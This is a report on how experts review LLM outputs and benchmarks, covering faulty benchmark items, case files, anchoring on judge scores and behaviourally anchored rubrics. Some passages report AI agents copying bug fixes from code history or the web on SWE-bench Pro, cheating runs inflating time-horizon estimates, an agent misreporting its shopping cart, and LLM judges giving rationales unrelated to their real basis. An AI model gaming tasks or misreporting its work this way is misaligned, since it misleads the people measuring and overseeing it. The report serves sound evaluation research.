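It would be a mistake to rank these benchmarks by their error rates, because the audits selected their questions in different ways:

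| Audit | Questions behind the rate | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| *Fantastic Bugs* | The 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark | Up to 84% faulty |
| *BioEVAL* | The 20 hardest and 20 of the easiest, out of 380 | 21 of 40 needed revision or removal |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently | At least 59.4% faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro | The 731 public tasks | About 30% broken (estimate) |
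| FrontierMath | The whole benchmark | Errors addressed in 42% |

The 59.4% fault rate for SWE-bench Verified comes from problems that a strong model had trouble with, where faults are likely to be more common, so the benchmark as a whole may not be twice as faulty as SWE-bench Pro.

### When the expert has to read the whole run

An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may not deserve a pass even if the question is sound and the final answer is correct. An agent that fixes a bug may have worked out the solution or copied it from somewhere. The final code can be identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to read the record of the run, which shows the commands the agent used, the files and web pages it opened, and the changes it made.

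In SWE-bench Pro, a project's stored history of code changes can contain the fix that the agent is supposed to write. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from these histories. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used an AI agent to check the records of other agents' runs. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its "Max" setting had retrieved the fix from the code history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

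The score fell by 14 points, much less than the 63% might suggest. If that figure holds for all successful runs, the model retrieved the fix in about 55% of all runs and succeeded without doing so in about 32%. Counting every retrieval as a failure would have given a score of 32%, while excluding those runs would have given about 71% (32 out of 45), assuming that no failed run involved retrieval. The second result is close to the 73.0% that Opus 4.8 scored without access, so the model could apparently have solved most of the tasks for which it looked up the answer.

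A suspiciously high score can be a reason to read the records. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that doesn't cheat should rarely score much above 70%, though it may pass some broken tasks by luck. The 87.1% score would therefore have justified a closer look by itself. Reviewers may still miss a fix that the model memorised in training, because the model can write it down without opening any suspicious file.

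METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, evaluated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

An invented example shows how the counting rule can have such a large effect. An agent attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves 8 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on the other 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by 10 points, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is 8, about 26 or 64 hours, respectively,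 for the same runs.

METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so neither 71 nor 270 hours is a dependable estimate. The choice between the three rules also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a team that needs to know how often it can use the agent's work. An evaluator who wants to know what the model is capable of would do better to block the shortcut and rerun the tasks, as Cursor did. Either way, someone first has to decide which runs involved cheating, and looking up an old code change may be normal programming work unless the instructions forbid it.

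## What case material does a reviewer need?

A reviewer needs the record of the run to find out whether a coding agent copied its fix. Other faults show up only in other documents, and even a very good expert will miss them if the case file leaves those documents out.

| Material | An error nobody can detect without it |
|---|---|
| System instructions (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | A bank's assistant recommends a fund although the bank told it not to |
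| Earlier turns of the conversation | The answer suggests penicillin to a patient who mentioned an allergy six messages earlier |
| The complete output | The last paragraph contradicts the first |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | The answer cites a real page that doesn't support it |
| The reference answer, with its source and date | The reference rests on a repealed law |
| The exact criterion | The judge scored agreement with the reference, and the expert is marking something else |
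| Facts about the user and the setting | Advice that suits most people would harm this one |

### Instructions and earlier turns

System instructions can also justify an output that looks poor. A lawyer might fault the answer "two months" as too short, unless the file shows that the developer told the model to reply in one sentence.

Without the earlier turns, reviewers seem to become more lenient. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, had crowdworkers judge replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations. Workers who saw no earlier turns rated more of the replies as relevant, probably because they had nothing to hold against them. The researchers also tried replacing the conversation with something shorter:

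| Earlier material shown | Agreement on relevance (kappa) | Agreement on usefulness (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's original request only | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's request as restated by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on usefulness fell when workers saw all seven messages. They also saw the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with the earlier conversation.

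Workers agreed most when they saw only the original request, but Siro and colleagues caution that the agreed label may not have been the most accurate. Film fans also tend to state their preference once, at the start, whereas a patient may mention an allergy at any point. A medical file therefore needs the whole conversation, perhaps with the original request at the top. GPT-4's versions did worse than the user's own words, so a summary is a poor substitute.

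The expert needs to see the complete output. If the software shows only the sentence the judge objected to, the expert can't see a correction two paragraphs later.

### What the model read and did

Seeing the retrieved documents helps a reviewer tell whether the search found the wrong document or the model misread the right one. These failures need different fixes.

A reviewer sometimes needs more than one document. Under Korean fire-safety rules, a floor counts as windowless if its openings cover no more than 1/30 of the floor area, but a different decree defines "floor area". A reviewer who has only the first rule can't tell whether a model was right to measure from the outer walls. *Beyond Case Law* contains 3,395 multiple-choice questions built on linked provisions like these. When the researchers withhold the second provision, the correct choice is "Cannot be answered with the given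 information".

For agents, the file should contain the actual results of each action, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes an agent ordering a pizza that logged putting three items in the cart. The study participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, have reviewers look first at the state of the website and the task's records, then at screenshots, the results of each action and the final answer. The agent's own notes come last and can never override the other evidence. Using this ranking, they reviewed runs of GPT-5.5 that an automatic evaluator had marked as failures. Across four set-ups with 165 tasks each, they found 47 successes that the evaluator had missed,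 which raised the success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They didn't review the runs that had passed, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

Reviewers can disagree even when they have a full record. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators read records of agents' runs and decided whether the agent had genuinely verified its work, but their agreement with each other was poor (kappa = 0.29).

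### The reference and the criterion

Some projects tell reviewers to trust the reference answer. *CLEV* (2025), for example, instructs annotators to base their verdict primarily on it. This works for checking whether a judge compared two texts correctly, but a reviewer who follows the rule can't discover that the reference is wrong.

Expert reviewers should treat the reference as one piece of evidence, which they can reject. The file should show who wrote the reference, when, from what source and for which country. A quick web search can't safely replace this information. Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, but *Beyond Case Law* reports that commercial search engines often rank pages with the old code highest. A reviewer who searches to confirm an outdated reference could find the same outdated page it was based on.

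It might help to have experts answer the question before they see the reference. This is a guess, because experiments that show the reference to only some experts are hard to find.

The file should include the exact wording of the criterion given to the judge. If the judge checked whether the answer matched the reference, but the lawyer marks whether it is legally correct, they can disagree even if neither made a mistake.

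### Missing facts and disagreement among physicians

Conversations often lack facts about the user, which may be one reason experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response in the health benchmark met a given criterion. The judgements cover 29,511 response-criterion pairs, 94.1% of which were judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

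To find out what the verdicts depend on, Borgohain and Mariathas treat each one (1 for "met", 0 for "not met") as a sum:

verdict = average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect is positive for a lenient physician, and the criterion effect is positive for a criterion that responses usually meet. The variances of the three effects add up to the total variance of the verdicts:

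| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder, left to the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Strict and lenient physicians are not the main source of disagreement, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't, because the model has no term for the case itself. A rough calculation can separate the two. If the verdicts on a case have variance v, two physicians will disagree on it with probability 2v. They disagreed about 22% of the time, so v averages about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% that comes from some physicians being stricter than others leaves about 59% for disagreement over particular cases.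 The remaining 23 points or so of the 81.8% are real differences between responses.

Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The criterion explained only about 4–7% of the variation in disagreement. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and predictions based on the meaning of the text were no better than chance. It would therefore be hard to write a routing rule that picks out the disputed cases in advance.

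The kind of uncertainty in the user's question did stand out. Physicians had agreed on it in a separate process for 8,526 of the cases.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed | Odds relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute, meaning disputed cases divided by undisputed ones, are 0.39 (28.0/72.0) for incomplete or ambiguous questions and 0.15 (13.2/86.8) for questions without uncertainty, a ratio of about 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that the evidence is divided and that a response should say so, but make different assumptions about what a question leaves out.

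This suggests, but doesn't prove, that adding context would reduce disagreement, because nobody added the missing facts to the same cases and had physicians mark them again. Incomplete questions may also cause disagreement for other reasons. For example, physicians may more often have to decide whether the response asked for the right information. Cases about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group in the benchmark, at 30.0%.

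The type of uncertainty also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so it is a poor guide to whether physicians will dispute a particular case. Adding context could still be worthwhile, because if it brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, the disagreement rate across the 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. Even in that best case, most of the disputes would remain. Some may come from physicians who would not repeat their own verdict. No physician in the data marked the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

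### Adding the missing facts

The closest thing to the missing experiment used online workers instead of physicians. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had the workers compare two models' answers to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some workers also saw made-up facts about the user, for instance that the user had high blood pressure.

When the workers had these facts but the models didn't, agreement among the workers rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points for each of three pairs of models, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The facts did change some preferences. Without them, workers preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 405B by 59% to 38%. With them, the result was 46% to 36%, and ties rose from 4% to 18%. Workers with the facts also gave fewer reasons about style or length.

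However, these workers first had to check whether each answer suited each fact. Some of the effect may come from this extra check, which would be easy to add to any review form.

Missing facts can also hide danger. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge rated the safety of advice about health and money at about 5 out of 7. When the judge had information showing that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness and isolation, it rated the same advice at about 3. Nobody checked these scores against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But like the film study, the result suggests that evaluators who know less give higher scores. The gap did not fully close when the question included up to five facts about the user, so even a fairly open user may leave out something the reviewer needs.

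Extra facts can make a verdict on the model unfair, though. If the lawyer knows that the tenant lives in England, "two months" may look right even though the model could only have guessed. The file should mark which facts the model had. The lawyer can then judge separately whether the answer was right for this tenant and whether it was a sensible reply to the question.

### What a longer file costs

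There is little evidence on how much time a fuller file takes. Siro and colleagues argue that less context saves effort but report no timings. None of these experiments timed domain experts on a short and a long version of the same case.

Studies of how people read the records of agents' runs come closest. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees of a technology company judge whether an agent's answers were correct. The participants could always open the full record, but they started from one of three summaries:

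| Summary | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 57% | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Text linked to screenshots | 63% | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 77% | 65% | 525 seconds |

The checklist led to the most correct verdicts and took about a third longer. But each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the tasks were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

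A third study balanced the tasks and linked the checklist to the full record. Accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% with the ordinary display, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the checklist (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6). This may be because the researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own claims, so it could show a green tick next to a requirement the agent had not met. In a case file, it would be safer to leave the boxes empty for the reviewer to tick.

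Better displays help people find information in a record. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered questions about coding agents' runs, including where errors had occurred. With a visual display, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the raw logs. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar improvement, from 80% to 93%, in a test with eight people. But finding a step in a record is easier than deciding whether the result is acceptable.

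If a fuller file makes each review a third longer, a team can do only 750 reviews in the time 1,000 would have taken, and its margin of error grows by about 15%. This is usually a good trade if the shorter file lacks the information reviewers need to detect a type of error, because extra reviews using that file would miss the error too.

Still, reviewers may not read everything they receive. In interviews reported in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), seventeen developers described their oversight of agents as spot checks and quick judgements, not full review. So it makes sense to put the question, the output and the criterion on the first page and link to everything else.

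### When the material is not enough

If a form offers only "acceptable" and "not acceptable", reviewers have to guess when something is missing, and the film study suggests they will tend to guess "acceptable". A third option, "cannot be decided from this material", removes the need to guess.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered a similar option in their second study, and realised while the study was running that this option was a valid answer to several tasks. The annotation scheme in *Real-World Summarization* (2025) also has a category for claims that nobody can check. The LLM judge Gemma 3 underused this category compared with the human annotators, so a team shouldn't rely on an LLM judge to detect missing material.

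A completed record for the tenancy case could look like this, with the details invented except for the English rules:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "How much notice does my landlord have to give before raising the rent?" (10 June 2026) |
| System instructions | Answer tenants' questions in one sentence |
| Earlier turns | None |
| Complete output | "Two months." |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | None |
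| Reference | One month, from a guide to renting in England, March 2025 |
| Criterion | The notice period is correct under the law that applies to this tenant |
| Facts about the tenant that the model had | None |
| Facts that only the reviewer has | None |
| Options for the verdict | Acceptable / not acceptable / cannot be decided from this material |
| **Verdict** | **Cannot be decided from this material** |
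| Reason | In England, landlords must give two months' notice from 1 May 2026, but a notice served on the old form before then is still valid. Other countries have their own rules. |
| Missing facts | Where the flat is; when the landlord served the notice, if there is one |
| Problem with the reference | Out of date for new notices in England |
| Cause of the flag | Outdated reference and incomplete question |
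| Repair | Correct and date the reference; add the place and date to the question |
| Reviewer and time | Housing lawyer, England; 12 minutes |

The record leaves out the judge's score and rationale, which might sway the lawyer.

The verdict applies only to this output under this criterion. If the criterion were "names the place whose law it applies", the lawyer could fail the answer "two months" straight away.

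Reviewers could also use the third option to avoid hard cases, so the form should require them to name the missing fact. Someone can then look for it and send the case back. If nobody can find it, as with a benchmark question about an imaginary tenant, the question needs to change.

Undecided cases also have to stay in the statistics. Suppose experts review a random sample of 400 outputs and find 8 faulty ones and 12 that they can't decide. The error rate in the sample is between 2% (8 out of 400) and 5% (20 out of 400). Dropping the undecided cases would give 2.1% and hide the possibility that the true rate is more than twice as high.

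## Should a reviewer see the automated score and rationale?

The housing lawyer in the tenancy case reached a verdict without seeing the automated judge's score of 1 out of 5 or its rationale, "contradicts the reference". Seeing them might have cut the review to less than 12 minutes, but it might also have made the lawyer too quick to agree with the judge. How much that risk matters depends on whether the team wants to measure the judge's accuracy, fix the judge, or clear a queue of doubtful outputs.

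### What a rationale can add

A rationale can help a reviewer decide where to look first. If an automated judge marks down a ten-page hospital summary and quotes the line with a wrong dose, a pharmacist can start with that line. The rationale can also help developers fix the scoring setup. If a judge marks down an answer as "too short" when the developer asked for one sentence, the judge probably never received the system instructions.

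LLMs also detect things that people overlook. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labelled what short texts reveal about the speaker, in batches of more than 10,000. They sometimes missed a label that an LLM supplied, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

In code review, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors wrote fewer comments without an LLM's help, even though they typically spent 50 minutes on a task. Some of them lacked the knowledge a task required, so a specialist might gain less from that help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, which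 is a problem if the review is meant to correct the machine.

### How seeing a verdict first changes the review

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 Spanish participants judged whether defendants were guilty in three cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses.

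About half of the participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low), then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed their judgement. The rest saw the AI's rating before giving their own judgement.

| | Judged before seeing the AI's rating | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
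| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's incorrect rating, but only until they saw it. Their accuracy then fell to 43.2%, not significantly better than the 34.2% of those who saw the rating first. A blind first verdict is therefore useful only if the team doesn't let a later one overwrite it.

When participants confirmed or changed the AI's wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 agreed with it. Another 58 gave the correct answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". An expert influenced in the same way might turn a clear fail into a borderline pass, which is harder to notice than outright agreement with the AI.

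The last row of the table suggests that correct advice helps, which supports showing the rating. But in a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, correct advice made no significant difference. Wrong advice still shifted judgements by 9 to 10 points.

Suggestions from an LLM can also distort the data that teams use to evaluate it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when workers could not see them and 81–87% when they could. GPT-4's output was the same in both cases, but its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from those who had.

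The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain the increase. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and agreed with each other more. All five endorsed 38% of GPT-4's labels when the software highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% without suggestions. A team that measures reliability by agreement between reviewers would have mistaken the higher agreement for an improvement.

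Suppose the expert who labeled the 100 outputs in the first section's table had seen the judge's verdicts and adopted them in half of the 20 disagreements (6 of the 12 misses and 4 of the 8 false alarms). Agreement would rise from 80% to 90%, and kappa from 0.38 to about 0.68. The judge would appear to miss 6 of 20 faulty outputs instead of 12 of 22. Methods that use expert labels to correct the judge's scores would fail, because they rely on the differences between the labels and the scores.

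Reviewers don't reliably correct the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people could adjust an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they changed the worst estimates by less. A reviewer who sees a score of 88 on a legal draft that deserves 37 may therefore lower the score by far too little.

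Physicians and lawyers may resist wrong suggestions better than the laypeople in these experiments, but Agudo and colleagues cite two findings that give reason to doubt it. In one study, wrong warnings from prescribing software raised prescribing errors by 56.9%. In Catalonia, officials disagree in only 3.2% of cases with software that predicts reoffending, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend.

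### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if people can use it to check the answer. In its main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, so a person can follow the line without solving the maze. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the enthusiastic phrases, the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer liked the film.

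Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and looked for cases where people with AI explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in all five results with checkable explanations. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations were checkable.

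By their standard, "contradicts the reference" is a poor rationale, since the lawyer would still have to research the law. A quotation from the current rule, with its date and a link, would be much better.

Rationales are also less useful for passes than for fails. A pharmacist can quickly confirm a wrong dose that the judge has pointed out, but when the rationale is "no errors found", the pharmacist has to check the whole output. Rationales therefore help least with errors the judge has missed.

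Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested different kinds of help on a task similar to expert review. Online workers checked whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, and so did an AI rater with a search engine. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the workers' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers did better, with 71.3% correct to the AI's 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

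The researchers then varied what the workers could see. When the workers saw the AI's label, confidence and explanation, they relied on it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of human review. Showing the workers search results and quoted evidence without a conclusion worked better. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If people still decided the same 280 sentences, they must have got about 85% of them right.

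This result matters for expert review because experts, too, mostly receive cases where the judge is likely to be wrong, and the rationale in such a case may well support a wrong verdict. Once the workers had improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A specialist who has checked hundreds of similar answers may be more like these practised workers, so a team should test from time to time whether the help is still useful.

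### The stated reason may not be the real one

A judge can give a convincing reason for a score that it based on something else. To test this, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed five small open models pairs of summaries. In most tests, both were paraphrases by the same LLM, so neither should have been clearly better. The researchers labelled one as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of older software. They also tried swapping the labels and using official-looking badges that carried no information. A judge that relies only on the texts should ignore all of this:

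Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

Here r is the verdict, X stands for the texts and C for the labels. The explanation shouldn't depend on the labels either.

When the researchers replaced false labels with true ones, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts. The labels also affected explanations when the verdict stayed the same. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 25–43% of these explanations echoed the label, compared with at most about 10% for the other three models. (The paper also reports that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By its own formula, the old and new explanations would then have less in common than unrelated texts usually do, so this figure may measure something else.)

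In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations then reflected the padding, for instance by treating length as detail. A reviewer who reads that a summary is "more detailed" may not realise that the judge was responding to repetition.

It helped to require the judges to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then base their scores on those notes without changing them. The judges then changed only 5–22% of their verdicts after the labels were corrected. Telling them to work through the criteria without first locking their notes made little difference, and they changed 76–82%. When no labels were shown, the judges called 82–94% of the equal pairs a tie with locked notes and about 71–84% when they only worked through the criteria. They almost never called a tie when they gave a verdict straight away. The tests covered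 only summaries, and the paper gives no margins of error.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful for a single verdict. As Fok and Weld point out, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer if people can use it to check the answer. If a rationale points to a real overdose, the pharmacist can fail the output even if the judge marked it down for its tone. But an engineer who believed the same rationale might conclude that the judge detects overdoses reliably. To check, the engineer could correct only the dose and run the judge again. If the score stays the same, the dose probably wasn't the reason.

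### When another LLM reviews the verdict

Some teams have a second LLM check the first one's verdict before they involve an expert. The second judge shouldn't see the first score, because LLMs are prone to anchoring too.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, unrelated to the text's quality. With this prompt, seven of the eight models gave lower scores. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only about 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The attempt number and the mention of a revision may account for part of these drops.

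The researchers also used real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 cases that an older model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On another 219 cases, which the older model had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

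A warning to ignore earlier verdicts prevented this loss of accuracy. In a separate test on one summary, though, the warning didn't reduce the effect of a previous score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made it worse. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is simpler and safer. (Warnings can reduce AI's influence on people, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which tested non-experts on a simulated medical task.)

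### Four ways to run the review

| Procedure | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never show the score or rationale | Measuring the judge | Gives few clues about why the judge was wrong |
| Show both from the start | Clearing a queue, if the rationales are easy to check | Pulls reviewers towards the judge's verdict |
| Record a blind verdict, then reveal both | Measuring and repairing the judge | Takes longer, and the second verdict is not independent |
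| Experts write the criteria and an LLM matches them | Scoring many outputs for the same questions | Misses faults that no criterion mentions |

To evaluate an automated judge, a team needs ratings from people who haven't seen its scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated a sample of work blind. The correlation between the judge's scores and their average was 0.58 for image generation but only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. Even these correlations are generous, because they compare the judge with an average of several people rather than with one person. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports closer agreement in a blind check of 170 cases, where more than 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's on a five-point scale, though that isn't a strict test.

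Even if the score is hidden, a reviewer who receives only flagged outputs knows that something about each one looked bad. The team should mix in unflagged outputs without identifying them, which it also needs to do to find problems the automated scoring missed.

For clearing a queue, the evidence from Jain and colleagues suggests a compromise in which the team shows reviewers the disputed passage and the relevant source but holds back the score and the conclusion. Even a highlighted passage steers reviewers' attention, so the team shouldn't use the resulting verdicts to evaluate the automated judge.

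For repairs, it is best if the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the automated score and rationale. In the tenancy case, the lawyer would first record "cannot be decided from this material" and then see the judge's "contradicts the reference". This would suggest that the judge had relied on the outdated guide, which an engineer could confirm by rerunning the judge with a corrected reference. After seeing the judge's output, the lawyer could add a second verdict but not change the first, which the team would use to calculate agreement.

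If a reviewer's second verdict differs from the first, the judge may have pointed out a real error or may just have been persuasive, so the form should have a field for the fact that changed the reviewer's mind. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party examine conflicts between the person and the AI. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators also judged first, and an expert then settled disagreements with the LLM. Reviewing only these conflicts would mean a second look at just 20 of the 100 outputs in the table, but it would miss mistakes that the judge and the first reviewer shared.

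*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that experts write the criteria instead of reviewing the judge's verdicts. A lawyer would read several answers to the tenant's question, in random order and without the models' names, highlight important passages and write notes. Each note becomes a "nugget", a piece of information that an answer must have, should have or should avoid. An LLM may reword a nugget as a standard question, such as "What does the notice period depend on?", but may not add nuggets of its own. The software shows which answers match each nugget, and the lawyer can reword a nugget that matches too many or too few. The LLM then checks all the outputs against the finished list.

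Dietz built a prototype but reports no controlled test of it. The paper also overstates the finding of Agudo and colleagues by citing it as evidence that people blindly agree with AI. Only a sixth of the participants in their first experiment accepted the wrong rating. The division of labour is still plausible, because the better judges in PRBench matched experts on narrow criteria that professionals had written. Like any rubric, the list could have gaps, and an expert would have to check a sample of the LLM's matches without seeing its decisions. Writing the list makes sense when a team will score many outputs for the same question. When every question is new, it would usually be quicker for the expert to read the answer.

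## How do rubrics with behavioural anchors make ratings comparable?

An expert who writes criteria or marks answers has to decide what each score means. If a 3 is labelled "fairly accurate", two lawyers can agree on an answer's strengths and flaws and still score it differently. A behavioural anchor replaces that label with a description of what an answer at that score does, such as "states a rule without saying where it applies".

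### Building a scale from examples

The method comes from job appraisals. Smith and Kendall (1963), in *Retranslation of Expectations*, developed it with head nurses who had to rate other nurses. A team could use the same steps for LLM outputs:

1. Experts describe specific examples of good and bad work.
2. They sort similar examples into groups and define each group. The groups become the dimensions of the scale, such as legal accuracy or clarity.
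3. A second group of experts receives the definitions and the unsorted examples, and assigns each example to a dimension. The team drops examples that too many of them put somewhere else.
4. Experts rate how good the behaviour in each remaining example is, usually on a scale with five to nine points. The team drops examples with widely varying ratings and uses the rest as anchors.

The third step catches descriptions that are clear only to the people who wrote them. Suppose 20 housing lawyers place the example "asks which country the tenant lives in". Nine put it under legal accuracy, seven under helpfulness and four under clarity. Teams often require 50–75% agreement, and the largest group here is 45%, so they would drop the example.

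In the fourth step, an average can hide disagreement. Seven lawyers might rate two examples like this:

| Example | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a period without naming the country | 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3.0 | 0.58 |
| Tells the tenant to see a lawyer | 1, 2, 5, 4, 5, 1, 3 | 3.0 | 1.73 |

Both examples average 3, but only the first shows a reviewer what a 3 looks like. A cut-off of 1.5 excludes the second.

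Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) reviewed the early research and concluded that the strength of behaviourally anchored scales may lie mainly in the dimensions that experts choose. Whether the points on the scale carry descriptions or just numbers may matter less. According to that review and a later one by Kingstrom and Bass (1981), anchored ratings can still be unreliable or too lenient, and ratings on different dimensions don't always measure different things. A team with little time should therefore settle the dimensions first, because good anchors won't help much if they all describe a vague idea of "quality".

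### A scale for the tenant's question

In an invented case, a UK housing charity asks several models how much notice a private landlord must give before raising the rent. Two lawyers rate the legal accuracy of the answers, first with ordinary labels and then with behavioural anchors. A notice period is "current" if it is in force somewhere in the UK.

| Score | Label | Behavioural anchor |
|---|---|---|
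| 5 | Very accurate | States a current period, the country and the date of the rule |
| 4 | Mostly accurate | States a current period and the country, but no date |
| 3 | Fairly accurate | States a current period, but no country |
| 2 | Slightly accurate | States a period that a newer rule has replaced |
| 1 | Inaccurate | States a period that has never been the rule |

With the labels, lawyer A gives "Two months" a 4 because that is the new rule in England, while lawyer B gives it a 2 because the tenant may live elsewhere. Both know the law and have read the answer correctly.

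| Answer | Lawyer A, with labels | Lawyer B, with labels | Both lawyers, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two months." | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| "In England, two months." | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| "In England, one month." | 2 | 1 | 2 |
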